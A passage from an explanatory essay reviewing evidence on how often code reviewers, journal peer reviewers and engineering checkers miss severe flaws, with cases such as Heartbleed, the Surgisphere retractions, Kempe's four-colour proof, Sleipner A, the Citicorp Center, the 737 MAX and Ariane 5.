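The paper describes this as an eightfold increase in the probability of detection, but eight is again an odds ratio. Across both flaws, reviewers with no special instructions made 12 percent of the possible detections, and reviewers told only to focus on security made 54 percent, about four and a half times as many. The checklists made no significant further difference, even the one the researchers had built around this code and its flaws.

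A short instruction can therefore make a severe flaw much easier to catch, if someone knows which kind of harm to ask about. But more than half of the reviewers looking for security flaws still missed the logged password. Two security engineers who tried the task while the researchers were preparing it found both flaws, so what many ordinary developers missed was blatant to them.

In a 2013 experiment, 30 hired developers reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of the difference in how many they found may have come from how readily they reported suspected problems.

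### Which flaws get past real reviews

Paul, Turzo and Bosu studied code reviews in Chromium OS, the open-source version of the system that runs Google's Chromebook laptops, in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021). The project requires code reviews. They identified 516 reviews in which someone caught a security defect and 374 in which reviewers approved code containing a security defect that came to light later. The table shows some of the 15 kinds of defect.

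| Kind of defect | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| **Calling a function known to be dangerous** | 53 | 0 |
| **Failing to release a resource, such as memory, properly** | 71 | 4 |
| **Reading or writing outside a block of memory** | 42 | 16 |
| **Failing to check input** | 9 | 72 |
| **Failing to control who has access** | 8 | 58 |
| **Using a resource after releasing it** | 3 | 62 |
| **Failing to verify that data are genuine** | 0 | 13 |

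These counts don't give the share of all security defects that reviewers catch, because the researchers collected the two groups separately and neither group includes defects that nobody has found yet. They found the caught defects by searching review comments for words such as "race" and "overflow", which may have turned up some kinds of defect more easily than others. But this bias would have to be very strong to explain all of the differences in the table.

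Reviewers usually caught defects visible in a few lines but missed those they could find only by running the code or understanding a large part of the program. For example, a reviewer may have to follow memory through several files to notice that the program uses it after releasing it.

Severity doesn't explain well which defects reviewers caught. Calling a dangerous function for copying text can let an attacker overwrite memory and take control of a program, and so can using memory the program has already released. Reviewers caught all 53 calls to dangerous functions but only 3 of the 65 uses of a released resource.

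Paul and colleagues also found that reviewers were more likely to miss a defect when the change touched more folders, and less likely when the review took longer. The number of reviewers made no significant difference, as one would expect if reviewers share blind spots. To the researchers' surprise, people who had done more reviews were more likely to miss defects. Perhaps busy reviewers hurry, or get the hardest changes.

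Reviewers notice many kinds of security problem at least sometimes. Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2023) examined 135,560 review comments from two large projects, OpenSSL and PHP, and found security concerns in 35 of 40 categories of coding weakness. But comments record only what reviewers noticed, and reviewers who raise a concern about a weakness once may miss the same weakness many other times.

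### How long hidden flaws last

A vulnerability that gets past review and testing often stays in the code for years. *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), a report from the code-hosting company GitHub, found that vulnerabilities typically go undisclosed for 218 weeks, but warns that its method probably overstates the time. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) studied 11 open-source projects. A summary from the researchers' university, TU Darmstadt's *Paper accepted at USENIX Security '22*, puts the average lifetime at four years, ranging from about two in Chromium to about seven in OpenSSL. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* found that half of the vulnerabilities in another large sample remained unfixed for more than a year.

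If every hidden flaw had the same steady chance of discovery, an average of four years to discovery would mean that people find about 22 percent of the remaining flaws each year. The measured averages can't include flaws that are still hidden, and recent discoveries by AI systems suggest that some of these may be very old.

Heartbleed, one of the most serious vulnerabilities in the web's history, shows how such a flaw can survive. It was in OpenSSL, which a large share of websites used to encrypt connections. Two connected computers could check that their connection still worked by using a "heartbeat", in which one sent a short message and stated its length, and the other sent the same message back.

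OpenSSL didn't check the stated length. Suppose an attacker sent the five letters "hello" but said the message was 60,000 characters long. The server would reply with "hello" and the next 59,995 characters in its memory, which might include passwords or the secret key that protected the whole site.

An OpenSSL developer reviewed the code and accepted it at the end of 2011. It reached users in March 2012 and stayed there until April 2014, after researchers at Google and at Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, had independently found the flaw. Ordinary use didn't reveal it, because normal messages state the correct length. To catch it, a reviewer had to notice that a check was missing, which is harder than noticing a line that shouldn't be there. Once someone had pointed out the flaw, programmers could easily confirm it, and the repair took only a few lines.

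Heartbleed combined a type of flaw that the Chromium OS reviewers mostly missed, unchecked input, with a type they mostly caught, reading outside a block of memory. It lasted about two years in released software, much less than the seven-year average for OpenSSL flaws. People may have found it sooner because it was severe, perhaps because security researchers search hardest where a flaw would do the most damage, but one case isn't enough to establish this. Even after its discovery, the US government's vulnerability database rated its severity only 5 out of 10.

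### Does detection rise with severity?

Reviewers mostly find problems that are not severe. Mäntylä and Lassenius studied nine reviews at a software company and 23 by student groups. More than 70 percent of the findings concerned how easy the code was to understand or change. Only about 20 percent of the company's findings, and 13 percent of the students', were functional defects, which could make the program fail. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* reports a similar split, 75 to 25, among more than 1,400 changes that programmers made in reviewed code.

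Reviewers could produce these figures even if they were better at finding functional defects than maintenance problems. For example, if some code has 750 maintenance problems and 50 functional defects, reviewers might find 75 maintenance problems and 25 functional defects. Three-quarters of their findings would concern maintenance, but they would have caught 10 percent of the maintenance problems and 50 percent of the functional defects. Calculating a detection rate requires knowing what reviewers missed, which a list of findings doesn't include. Many functional defects are also mild.

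*Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (2019) compares how long patched vulnerabilities in Android had lasted across four severity levels. By the highest estimates, some flaws rated high severity and some rated low had lasted more than 6,000 days, or over 16 years, which is longer than Android had existed. High severity therefore doesn't guarantee early discovery, though a few extreme cases are weak evidence of how long flaws typically last.

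The studies suggest that detection depends mainly on whether reviewers know the defect pattern, how much code they must understand to see the defect, and whether they are looking for that kind of harm. Severity can help reviewers know the pattern and look for the harm, because people learn from past disasters what to look for and organisations tell reviewers to concentrate on the dangerous parts. But it doesn't reduce the amount of code a reviewer has to understand. In the Python study, nearly everyone missed a "<=" that merged two classes in a timetable, and the same mistake would look much the same in a program that controls a dose of radiation.

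Direct measurements are scarce. Mäntylä and Lassenius noted in 2009 that research on reviews often overlooked severity. Neither of the two experiments by Braz and colleagues varied severity separately from the type of flaw. A better experiment would plant mild and severe versions of the same mistake, equally hard to see, in similar programs. Companies could also record the severity of the defects their reviews catch and of those that surface later, but those records would omit defects that nobody has found yet.

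### More code and less review

Most of this evidence comes from code that people wrote and other people had time to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Changes per developer doubled within ten months. Each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle, and the share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to about 84 percent.

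Bodkin and colleagues found that reviewers wrote fewer comments per line on public AI research code from 224 organisations. People still reviewed about 80 percent of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, the same as in early 2024. But by June 2026, comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46 percent of the early-2024 rate for those changes, and to 36 percent of that rate for changes that did show AI use. Among 42 accounts that used automation to submit very many changes, the share that people reviewed fell from about half to less than 30 percent. Fewer comments suggest less attention, but reviewers might also have less to say if the code is cleaner or more repetitive.

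At the company, less human review didn't bring a higher revert rate, which is the share of changes that undo an earlier one. The rate fell slightly. This sounds reassuring, but people undo a change only after they notice something wrong with it. If they undo every faulty change they notice, then

revert rate = share of changes that are faulty × share of faulty changes that people notice.

A stable rate can mean that both shares stayed the same, or that they moved in opposite directions. In this invented example, the revert rate is 2 percent in every row:

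| | Changes | Faulty | Noticed and reverted | Not noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before AI** | 1,000 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| **With AI, if the code is better** | 2,000 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| **With AI, if the checking is worse** | 2,000 | 160 | 40 | 120 |

A manager who saw only the number of changes and reverts couldn't tell the last two rows apart, though one has twelve times as many hidden faults.

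Other measures at the company are inconclusive. Developers also repair faults by adding a fix rather than undoing the change, and bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, while all changes per developer grew 1.8-fold. He et al. couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. The researchers interpret their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss defects and incidents.

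The study's data end in April 2026, ten months after the order to double output. If vulnerabilities in the new code last as long as those in the 11 open-source projects, people will take an average of four years to find them.

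## How often do peer reviewers catch errors in research papers?

Scientific journals rely on peer review, a check much like code review. An editor sends a manuscript to a few experts, who recommend publishing, revising or rejecting it. They usually see only the manuscript, not the data behind it. Researchers have tested peer reviewers the way they tested the Python programmers, by planting errors.

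### Planted errors

In one of the best-known experiments, Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that the BMJ, a general medical journal, was about to publish, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. Nobody found more than five, and 16 percent found none, according to *Peer review* (Smith, 1997), an editorial by the journal's editor at the time. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor making reviewers sign their reports changed how many weaknesses they found.

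William Baxt and colleagues wrote a fake paper for their study *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998). It described a trial in which the drug propranolol relieved migraine, and it contained 10 major and 13 minor errors. They sent it to all 262 reviewers of the journal *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, and 203 replied.

In the largest experiment, which also tested the effects of training reviewers, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) put nine major and five minor errors into each of three published reports of medical trials (*Effects of training on quality of peer review*). About 600 BMJ reviewers agreed to take part, and between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. The averages for the three papers come from a later analysis by Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), *What errors do peer reviewers detect*.

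| Experiment | Errors counted | Average found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| **BMJ, eight weaknesses** | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| **Invented migraine paper** | 10 major | 3.4 | 34% |
| **BMJ training trial, first paper** | 9 major | 2.58 | 29% |
| **BMJ training trial, second paper** | 9 major | 2.71 | 30% |
| **BMJ training trial, third paper** | 9 major | 3.0 | 33% |

After the first paper, one group of reviewers attended a full day of training, another received a package to study at home, and a third got nothing. On the second paper, two to three months later, the untrained reviewers found 2.13 major errors on average, compared with 2.96 for those who attended the training day and 3.14 for those who received the package. About six months after the training, the remaining difference was no longer statistically significant. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, which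 pooled this trial with three others, found that training had no effect on the quality of reviews, though results varied a lot between trials.

The BMJ's day of training helped reviewers catch only one more error in nine. In the code review experiment with the logged password, a short instruction to focus on security raised detection far more. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but that instruction told people which kind of harm to look for, while the BMJ's training covered trials in general.

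### Major and minor errors

The 199 reviewers who recommended what to do with the migraine paper found, on average, 34 percent of its major errors and 23 percent of its minor ones. They therefore caught major errors about one and a half times as often. Part of that difference may come from reporting, since a reviewer who has spotted a serious flaw may not bother to mention a trivial one. And 68 percent of the reviewers missed one of the most serious flaws a paper can have, which is that its results didn't support its conclusions.

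In the BMJ training trial, reviewers caught biased randomisation most often. A randomised trial assigns treatments by chance so that the groups start out alike, and a biased method defeats that purpose. The flaw is severe, but it is also a standard thing to check in any trial. Like the programmers who recognised SQL injection, the reviewers may have found it because it was familiar. They were worse at noticing major errors about the context of a study.

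### Finding enough to reject

Trisha Greenhalgh, an Oxford professor of primary care, reviewed the BMJ's paper with eight weaknesses without knowing that it was a test. In a letter to Times Higher Education, she recalls that she listed three fatal flaws, told the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered to write more, but the editors never asked her to. She argues that the experiment treated reviewing as a search for errors, when it is a matter of judgement.

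An overseer has to reach a decision, which doesn't require a full list of faults. The reviewers did better when measured by their decisions. On the second paper in the training trial, 76 percent of untrained reviewers and 92 percent of those given the home package recommended rejection. But about a quarter of the untrained reviewers were still willing to consider a paper with nine major errors. For the migraine paper, 82 of 199 reviewers recommended acceptance or revision. The 15 who recommended acceptance had found only 17 percent of its major errors, and stopping early because they had enough reason to reject it can't explain what they missed.

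These papers were also unusually easy to reject. If a reviewer has a 30 percent chance of noticing each major error, and the chances are independent, the reviewer has a 96 percent chance of noticing at least one in a paper with nine, compared with 30 percent in a paper with only one. Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that BMJ reviewers would not normally receive such poor papers, and that some reviewers guessed the text had been corrupted and looked harder.

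### Contradictions in print

Planted errors may be harder or easier to find than real ones. *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* (Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues, 2015) used a published paper on stem cell treatment for heart failure that already contained 39 pairs of statements that couldn't both be true. For example, a measurement fell from 1,546 to 1,539, a change of −7, but one table gave the change as −29.3. Another table reported that 18.1 percent of 200 patients had a certain condition, which is impossible because that would be 36.2 patients.

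The researchers asked 260 people to examine the paper's tables and figures for contradictions. They missed 95.3 percent of the chances to find one, and 62 percent of them found none. Even the contradiction that people noticed most often was missed by 82 percent of readers. Nobody noticed that the paper's numbers also implied that one patient had scored −24.8 on a heart failure scale that has no negative values.

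Half of the readers were medical students, and the typical reader spent 20 minutes. But even readers who had published research and spent at least that long found only 11.5 percent of the contradictions. Many admitted afterwards that they had been reading for the paper's findings, despite the instruction. Readers needed arithmetic rather than expertise to find most of the contradictions, and a program that recalculated every percentage would have caught some of them.

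Such slips can be a sign of more serious problems. In a comparison of retracted and unretracted trial reports, the retracted ones had a median of four contradictions and the others had none. This somewhat supports the idea that badly flawed work looks flawed. But the signs here were a few wrong numbers in a table, which most readers don't check.

### Mistakes in recent AI papers

Reviewers of AI research have much more to read than they used to. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) note in *To Err Is Human* that submissions to ICLR, a leading AI conference, grew from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 for 2026. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, in 2,500 published papers from ICLR, the NeurIPS conference and a journal. The model flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99 percent of papers.

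The researchers went through 316 of the flagged mistakes and confirmed 263, or 83 percent. They also planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers, of which the model found 60 percent. If both rates held across the whole collection, the true average would be

4.66 × 0.83 ÷ 0.60,

or between six and seven mistakes per paper. That is a rough figure, because planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, and the researchers checked only papers that seemed to have a serious mistake.

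Most of the mistakes were minor, but about 27 percent of the papers had at least one flagged mistake that could change a result or mislead a reader. One paper gave the size of a public dataset as 30 million pairs when the dataset held about 0.3 million. Another contained a faulty proof about a method for analysing networks.

Flagged mistakes in NeurIPS papers rose from 3.8 per paper in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer appendices don't fully explain the rise, since it also appeared in the first ten pages. Overworked reviewers may be part of the reason, but the counts cover only mistakes that remained in the published papers. Reviewers might have caught many others, and authors might have added new ones while revising.

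The number of errors caught also depends on what a checker can see. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers, and the seven that every AI system missed were all omissions. The Heartbleed bug was also an omission, since the code lacked a length check.

### A database that outsiders couldn't see

On May 22, 2020, *The Lancet* published a study of 96,032 patients hospitalized with COVID-19. The study reported about 30 percent more deaths among those who took hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine, two malaria drugs that doctors were trying against the virus. The records came from Surgisphere, a US company whose founder was one of the four authors.

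Six days later, more than a hundred researchers raised ten concerns in an open letter, *Concerns regarding the statistical analysis and data integrity* (Watson et al., 2020). They compared the study with what they knew from other sources. The study counted more hospital deaths in five Australian hospitals than the whole country had recorded over the same period. It implied that Surgisphere's African hospitals had treated nearly a quarter of the continent's COVID-19 cases and recorded 40 percent of its deaths, all with advanced electronic monitoring. The average doses were above the US regulator's recommendation, although two-thirds of the data came from North America.

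A reviewer could have found the Australian error without the underlying data, but only by knowing or looking up how many Australians had died. Surgisphere said the error occurred because it had put an Asian hospital in the wrong group. *The Lancet* then published a correction, which said the findings hadn't changed. Watson told The BMJ that the correction dealt with only one of the ten concerns.

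Readers could also see several of the other problems without the data, such as the high doses and the lack of an ethics review. But they needed the data to confirm that the records were genuine, and the lead author had refused to share it, citing agreements with hospitals and governments. Three of the authors then arranged an independent audit, but Surgisphere wouldn't give the auditors the full dataset either. Two weeks after publication, Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel (2020) wrote in *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide* that they could no longer vouch for the data.

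On the same day, researchers who had used Surgisphere data in a second paper asked the *New England Journal of Medicine* to retract it, CIDRAP reports in *Authors retract controversial hydroxychloroquine study*. The journal had published it on May 1. According to a retraction statement quoted by the South China Morning Post, not all of the paper's authors had been given access to the raw data. A reviewer who has only the manuscript has little hope of checking data that even some of the authors haven't seen.

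### A proof that stood for eleven years

In mathematics, a paper normally gives reviewers everything they need to check the result. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a border have different colours. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood found a flaw in it in 1890.

Every such map has at least one country with five or fewer neighbours. Kempe set that country aside, coloured the rest of the map and then put it back. If its neighbours used only three colours, it could take the fourth. If they used all four, he had to free one.

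Suppose the missing country has four neighbours, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in order around it. The red neighbour forms a chain with every red or green country connected to it through other red and green countries. If this chain doesn't include the green neighbour, swapping red and green throughout it turns the red neighbour green and frees red for the missing country. If the chain does include the green neighbour, it separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one. Swapping blue and yellow in the chain that starts at the blue neighbour then leaves the yellow neighbour unchanged, which frees blue.

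This argument is sound. With five neighbours, though, one colour appears twice. Theorem of the Day uses the order red, blue, green, yellow, blue. In the hardest case, Kempe made two swaps, one to turn the first blue neighbour yellow and one to turn the second blue neighbour green. Either swap works by itself. But the first swap also turns some yellow countries blue, and the second turns some green countries blue. Heawood drew a map on which one of those yellow countries borders one of those green ones, so making both swaps leaves two bordering countries blue.

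Heawood's counterexample refuted the proof but not the theorem, since his map can be coloured correctly in another way. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976 with the help of a computer.

Kempe's mistake was hard to see because the faulty case with five neighbours looked so much like the sound case with four. According to MacTutor's *The four colour theorem*, Kempe published two improved versions of the proof, and the physicist Peter Guthrie Tait wrote two papers after reading one of them. Neither noticed the gap. It isn't clear how many other people tried to check the proof in those eleven years. Anyone could confirm the flaw with coloured pencils once they had Heawood's map, and a computer proof checker would have rejected the faulty step.

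### Does later correction make up for it?

Defenders of peer review point out that nobody designed it to detect fraud or rerun analyses. Reviewers in the BMJ training trial spent just under two hours on a paper, which is enough to judge an argument but not to audit a database. Smith, though a critic, noted in 1997 that nobody had ever compared reviewed journals with journals that published without review, so the experiments don't show how much worse papers would be without peer review. Defenders also rely on scientists to correct mistakes after publication.

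This defence accounts for Surgisphere's missing data, but not for the planted errors, which reviewers could have found by reading. The case for later correction depends on how long it takes and what people do in the meantime. Kempe's error stood for eleven years, and mathematicians wasted some effort because of it. The *Lancet* paper was retracted after two weeks, but within days of its publication the World Health Organization had stopped recruiting patients to the hydroxychloroquine part of its trial, Britain's regulator had asked for a pause in all trials of the drug, and France had changed its treatment advice. The WHO resumed recruiting nine days after it stopped.

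The *Lancet* correction was fast partly because the paper influenced health policy. According to the open letter, this influence led researchers around the world to examine the paper closely. In this case, the severity of the errors made them easier to find, but only after governments had acted on the paper.

Errors can also go uncorrected after someone has found them. Critics had already told the journal about the contradictions in the stem cell paper that Cole and colleagues used. The journal had the statistics reviewed again and let the paper stand, without telling readers about the contradictions. When Cole and colleagues showed the contradictions to their 260 readers and asked whether the paper's conclusion was correct, 22 percent of those who answered still thought it was.

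Doctors who rely on a flawed paper can do a lot of harm before it is corrected. Joachim Boldt, a German anaesthetist, was a leading expert on the fluids hospitals give patients through a drip, and he recommended a type based on hydroxyethyl starch. He had fabricated or falsified data, including the results of clinical trials. When other researchers pooled the trials without his fabricated data, they found that patients given the starch had a higher risk of death and acute kidney injury than those given other fluids.

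## How have flawed engineering designs passed expert review?

Severe errors in engineering designs have got past expert checks, even though these checks are often stricter than those for research papers. Engineers calculate whether a structure can bear its loads, test models of it and follow official codes. Regulators must also approve some designs, such as airliners, before anyone can use them.

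Many of these errors were latent flaws, which are defects that are present from the start but do no harm until particular conditions occur. Suppose a builder forgets to bolt the roof of a house to its walls. The roof's weight holds it in place, and a family may live under it for thirty years before a storm lifts it off. Similarly, Heartbleed did no harm until someone sent a message with a false length. A latent flaw isn't always subtle, since anyone who climbed into the attic might notice the missing bolts. But ordinary use won't reveal it, so someone has to find it by inspection or by a test that recreates the dangerous conditions.

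### The Sleipner A platform

The Sleipner A platform was to produce gas in the North Sea for Statoil, Norway's state oil company. Its 57,000-ton deck would stand on a hollow concrete base with 24 round cells, each 12 metres across, and four tall shafts. Where three cells met, they left a triangular gap called a tricell. Seawater filled the tricells once the tops of the cells were under water, so the walls around each tricell had to withstand the water pressure.

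The designers checked the walls with NASTRAN, a popular program for finite element analysis, which divides a structure into many small pieces and calculates the stress in each. The pieces represented the real structure poorly around the tricells, so the analysis underestimated the shear stress, which pushes one part of a wall sideways past the next. SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, puts the underestimate at 47 percent, and NAFEMS (2016), an association for engineers who use such programs, puts it at about 45 percent.

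The walls looked sound because they were strong enough for the stress the computer had calculated, so a reviewer who checked them against that figure would have found nothing wrong. But the computer calculated only 53 units of stress for every 100 units of true stress. Even with a generous margin, a wall built 50% stronger than the calculation required would have withstood only about 80 units.

Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Failure of an Offshore Platform* explains that the wall that failed had no stirrups, which are loops of steel that resist shear, because the analysis had seriously underestimated the load. Other steel bars ran into the wall but were too short to help much. If they had been about half a metre longer, or if the stirrups had continued higher up, the tricell could have withstood about 20 more metres of water. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997) attributes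 the loss to the combination of the inaccurate analysis and the poor arrangement of the steel.

On August 23, 1991, workers were lowering the base of the Sleipner platform into a Norwegian fjord to prepare for fitting the deck. The water pressure increased as the base descended, and a wall gave way. The base sank, and its impact with the seabed registered 3.0 on the Richter scale and left a pile of debris 220 metres down. Nobody was hurt, but the loss was about $700 million. The builder, Norwegian Contractors, then tested eight full-scale sections, and Industriminne Draugen's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018) reports that the tests confirmed the engineers' explanation of the failure.

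A concrete wall is an analog system in Parnas's sense, but the faulty analysis got the limit of the wall's normal operating range wrong.

### The Citicorp Center

The Citicorp Center is a 59-storey tower in Manhattan, completed in 1977. A church owned one corner of the site, so the structural engineer, William LeMessurier, stood the tower on four nine-storey columns, one at the middle of each side. This let one corner of the tower hang over a new church and another over a plaza. Large V-shaped steel braces behind the walls carried the force of the wind to the columns.

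LeMessurier had checked the braces against winds that hit one face of the building squarely. *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis* (Morgenstern, 1995) reported that this was the only wind calculation New York's building code required. A Canadian laboratory also tested scale models in a wind tunnel. The plans called for welded joints in the braces, but the steel company proposed bolts, which were cheaper, and LeMessurier's New York office agreed in August 1974.

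Each decision looked sound by itself. In a building with columns at its corners, winds that hit a face squarely are the worst case, and bolts are strong enough for most joints. But some engineers think the designers should have considered diagonal winds anyway. Penn State's *Citicorp Center* notes that the city's code covered wind from any direction until 1968, and it cites an engineering author, Kremer, who says checking diagonal winds was standard practice in the early 1970s.

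In June 1978 a student called with a question about the columns, which led LeMessurier to calculate the effect of diagonal winds. Morgenstern describes the caller as a young man whose name was lost. Later accounts identify the student as Diane Hartley of Princeton, and AIA Trust's *LeMessurier Stands Tall* (2016) reports that her own calculations had shown much higher stresses from diagonal winds.

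LeMessurier found that a diagonal wind increased the force in half of the braces by 40 percent. Welded joints could have taken the extra load, but a few weeks earlier he had learned about the bolts. The wind tries to pull each joint apart, while the weight of the building presses it together, so the bolts have to carry only the difference. On a scale where a face wind pulls with a force of 100, Morgenstern's figures work out like this:

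| | Pull from the wind | Weight pressing the joint together | Load on the bolts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Face wind** | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| **Diagonal wind** | 140 | 75 | 65 |

A 40 percent increase in the wind's pull increased the load on the bolts by 160 percent. LeMessurier's team had also classed the braces as trusses rather than columns, so the standard safety margin for column joints didn't apply.

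LeMessurier calculated that a storm strong enough to break the weakest joint, on the thirtieth floor, would occur about once every 16 years. At that rate, the chance of at least one such storm in ten years is about 48 percent. A heavy block near the top reduced the building's swaying and lengthened the interval to 55 years, but it needed electricity, which might fail in a storm. Welders secretly reinforced the joints at night while office staff used the building by day. The public didn't learn of the danger until Morgenstern's article appeared 17 years later.

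Engineers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology have since questioned whether diagonal winds endangered the tower. NIST's *Blown Away* describes their analysis, which used detailed wind-tunnel measurements of a similarly shaped building and found that face winds put more strain on the tower than diagonal winds do. If the designers had made the tower safe against face winds, it would also have been safe against diagonal winds, whether its joints were bolted or welded.

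One of these engineers, Duthinh, later examined the original wind-tunnel results in *Modern reassessment of the Citicorp building design wind loads* and proposed an explanation for the alarm. LeMessurier appears to have treated a diagonal wind as two winds, each blowing straight at one face of the building, whose full effects arrive at the same moment, which doesn't happen. The computers of the time couldn't combine the changing forces properly.

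If Duthinh is right, the experts LeMessurier consulted in 1978 may also have accepted a doubtful assumption. Leslie Robertson, an engineer the lawyers brought in, had said only that "if this is in fact the case, you have a very serious problem". But the new analysis doesn't prove that the repairs were unnecessary. It depends on the assumption that the tower was safe against face winds, and the bolts may have lacked the usual safety margin in any wind. Reinforcing them was the cautious choice because it cost far less than a collapse would have.

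### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down by moving the stabilizer, a small wing at the tail. MCAS acted when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS needed a high reading from only one.

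Boeing's engineers and pilots assessed what would happen if MCAS activated when it shouldn't, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX, though it had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigator, the NTSB, says Boeing rated the hazard "major", the second of four levels, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". It says Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise the unwanted movement, counter it immediately and, if it continued, follow the standard procedure for a runaway stabilizer.

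Following FAA guidance, Boeing allowed pilots one second to recognise a fault and three seconds to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees a second, so in that time it would move

0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees,

which a pilot could correct without difficulty. The FAA later asked a team of experts from eleven agencies to review the certification. In Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the team reported that it had found no studies to support the four seconds. It did find a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the fault.

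Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator, but the test moved the stabilizer without simulating the faulty sensor that might cause the movement. On a real flight, the sensor's bad reading would also shake the control column and set off speed and altitude warnings. The crew would have to work out which of several alarms mattered, whereas the pilots in the simulator had one clear problem to solve. If the crew corrected the movement while the reading stayed high, MCAS would push the nose down again five seconds later.

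Reviewers at the FAA also had trouble seeing the whole system. Boeing had first designed MCAS for high speeds and later extended it to low speeds, but some of the certification documents didn't reflect the changes. Separate groups at the FAA received only fragments of the information about MCAS. The review team thought that if the agency's technical staff had known the details, they would probably have demanded further analysis, which would probably have revealed the danger.

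But some people at Boeing had seen signs of it. A 2020 report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes a test pilot who took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". In 2016 a Boeing employee who represented the FAA also raised concerns about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation. So the flaw was subtle to FAA reviewers with the information they had, but not to everyone involved. Warnings didn't stop the flights at Boeing, just as they hadn't at NASA before the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia.

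On October 28, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew to use the switches that cut power to the stabilizer's motor. They landed safely but didn't report having used the switches. The next day the same aircraft took off with a different crew. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

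Nine days later the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for handling this kind of fault to the flight manual. On March 10, 2019, a faulty reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. Flight recorder data suggest the crew did cut the power, but by then the stabilizer was so far out of position that they had to keep pulling hard to stay level. They apparently restored the power shortly before the crash, which killed all 157 people on board. Indonesia's official inquiry into the first crash, quoted in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, concluded that the assumptions about how crews would respond "turned out to be incorrect".

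The low hazard rating made the error harder to find, because aircraft makers and regulators scrutinize a system less when its rating is low. A rating that is too low is therefore more likely to go uncorrected.

### Ariane 5

An assumption can also start out true and become false when people use a design somewhere else. On June 4, 1996, Europe's new Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board traced the loss to guidance software that had worked well on the earlier Ariane 4 (*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, 1996).

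The software stored a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed in a format that can't hold numbers above 32,767. The value stayed below that limit on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast, and the value exceeded it. The software then shut down the guidance unit, as its specification required. A backup unit running the same software had just shut down for the same reason. The calculation that failed had no use on Ariane 5 after lift-off.

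The engineers had considered this kind of error and identified seven values that might not fit. They protected four and left the other three unprotected because they believed those would stay small enough. But the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the guidance unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. In simulations of the whole flight, the engineers replaced the unit with a software model. The board found that a ground test with realistic flight data would have exposed the fault.

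### The assumption and the combination

In each case reviewers checked something real but took something else for granted:

| Design | What people checked | What they took for granted |
|---|---|---|
| **Sleipner A** | Whether the walls could bear the calculated stress | That the computer had calculated the stress correctly |
| **Citicorp Center** | Face winds, and whether bolts could replace welds | That neither decision affected the other |
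| **737 MAX** | Whether pilots could correct the stabilizer's movement | That they would recognise the problem in time among other alarms |
| **Ariane 5** | The guidance unit by itself, and the rest of the rocket with a model of it | That limits suited to Ariane 4 still applied |

Checking a calculation again doesn't test the assumption it starts from. Reviewers who all accept the same underestimate of the stress on a wall will miss the same error, much as Ariane 5's two guidance units both failed from the same error.

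Combinations of parts are hard to check because there are so many. A design with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts, and many more groups of three or four. Reviewers have to choose which combinations to examine, and they usually choose those they already suspect.

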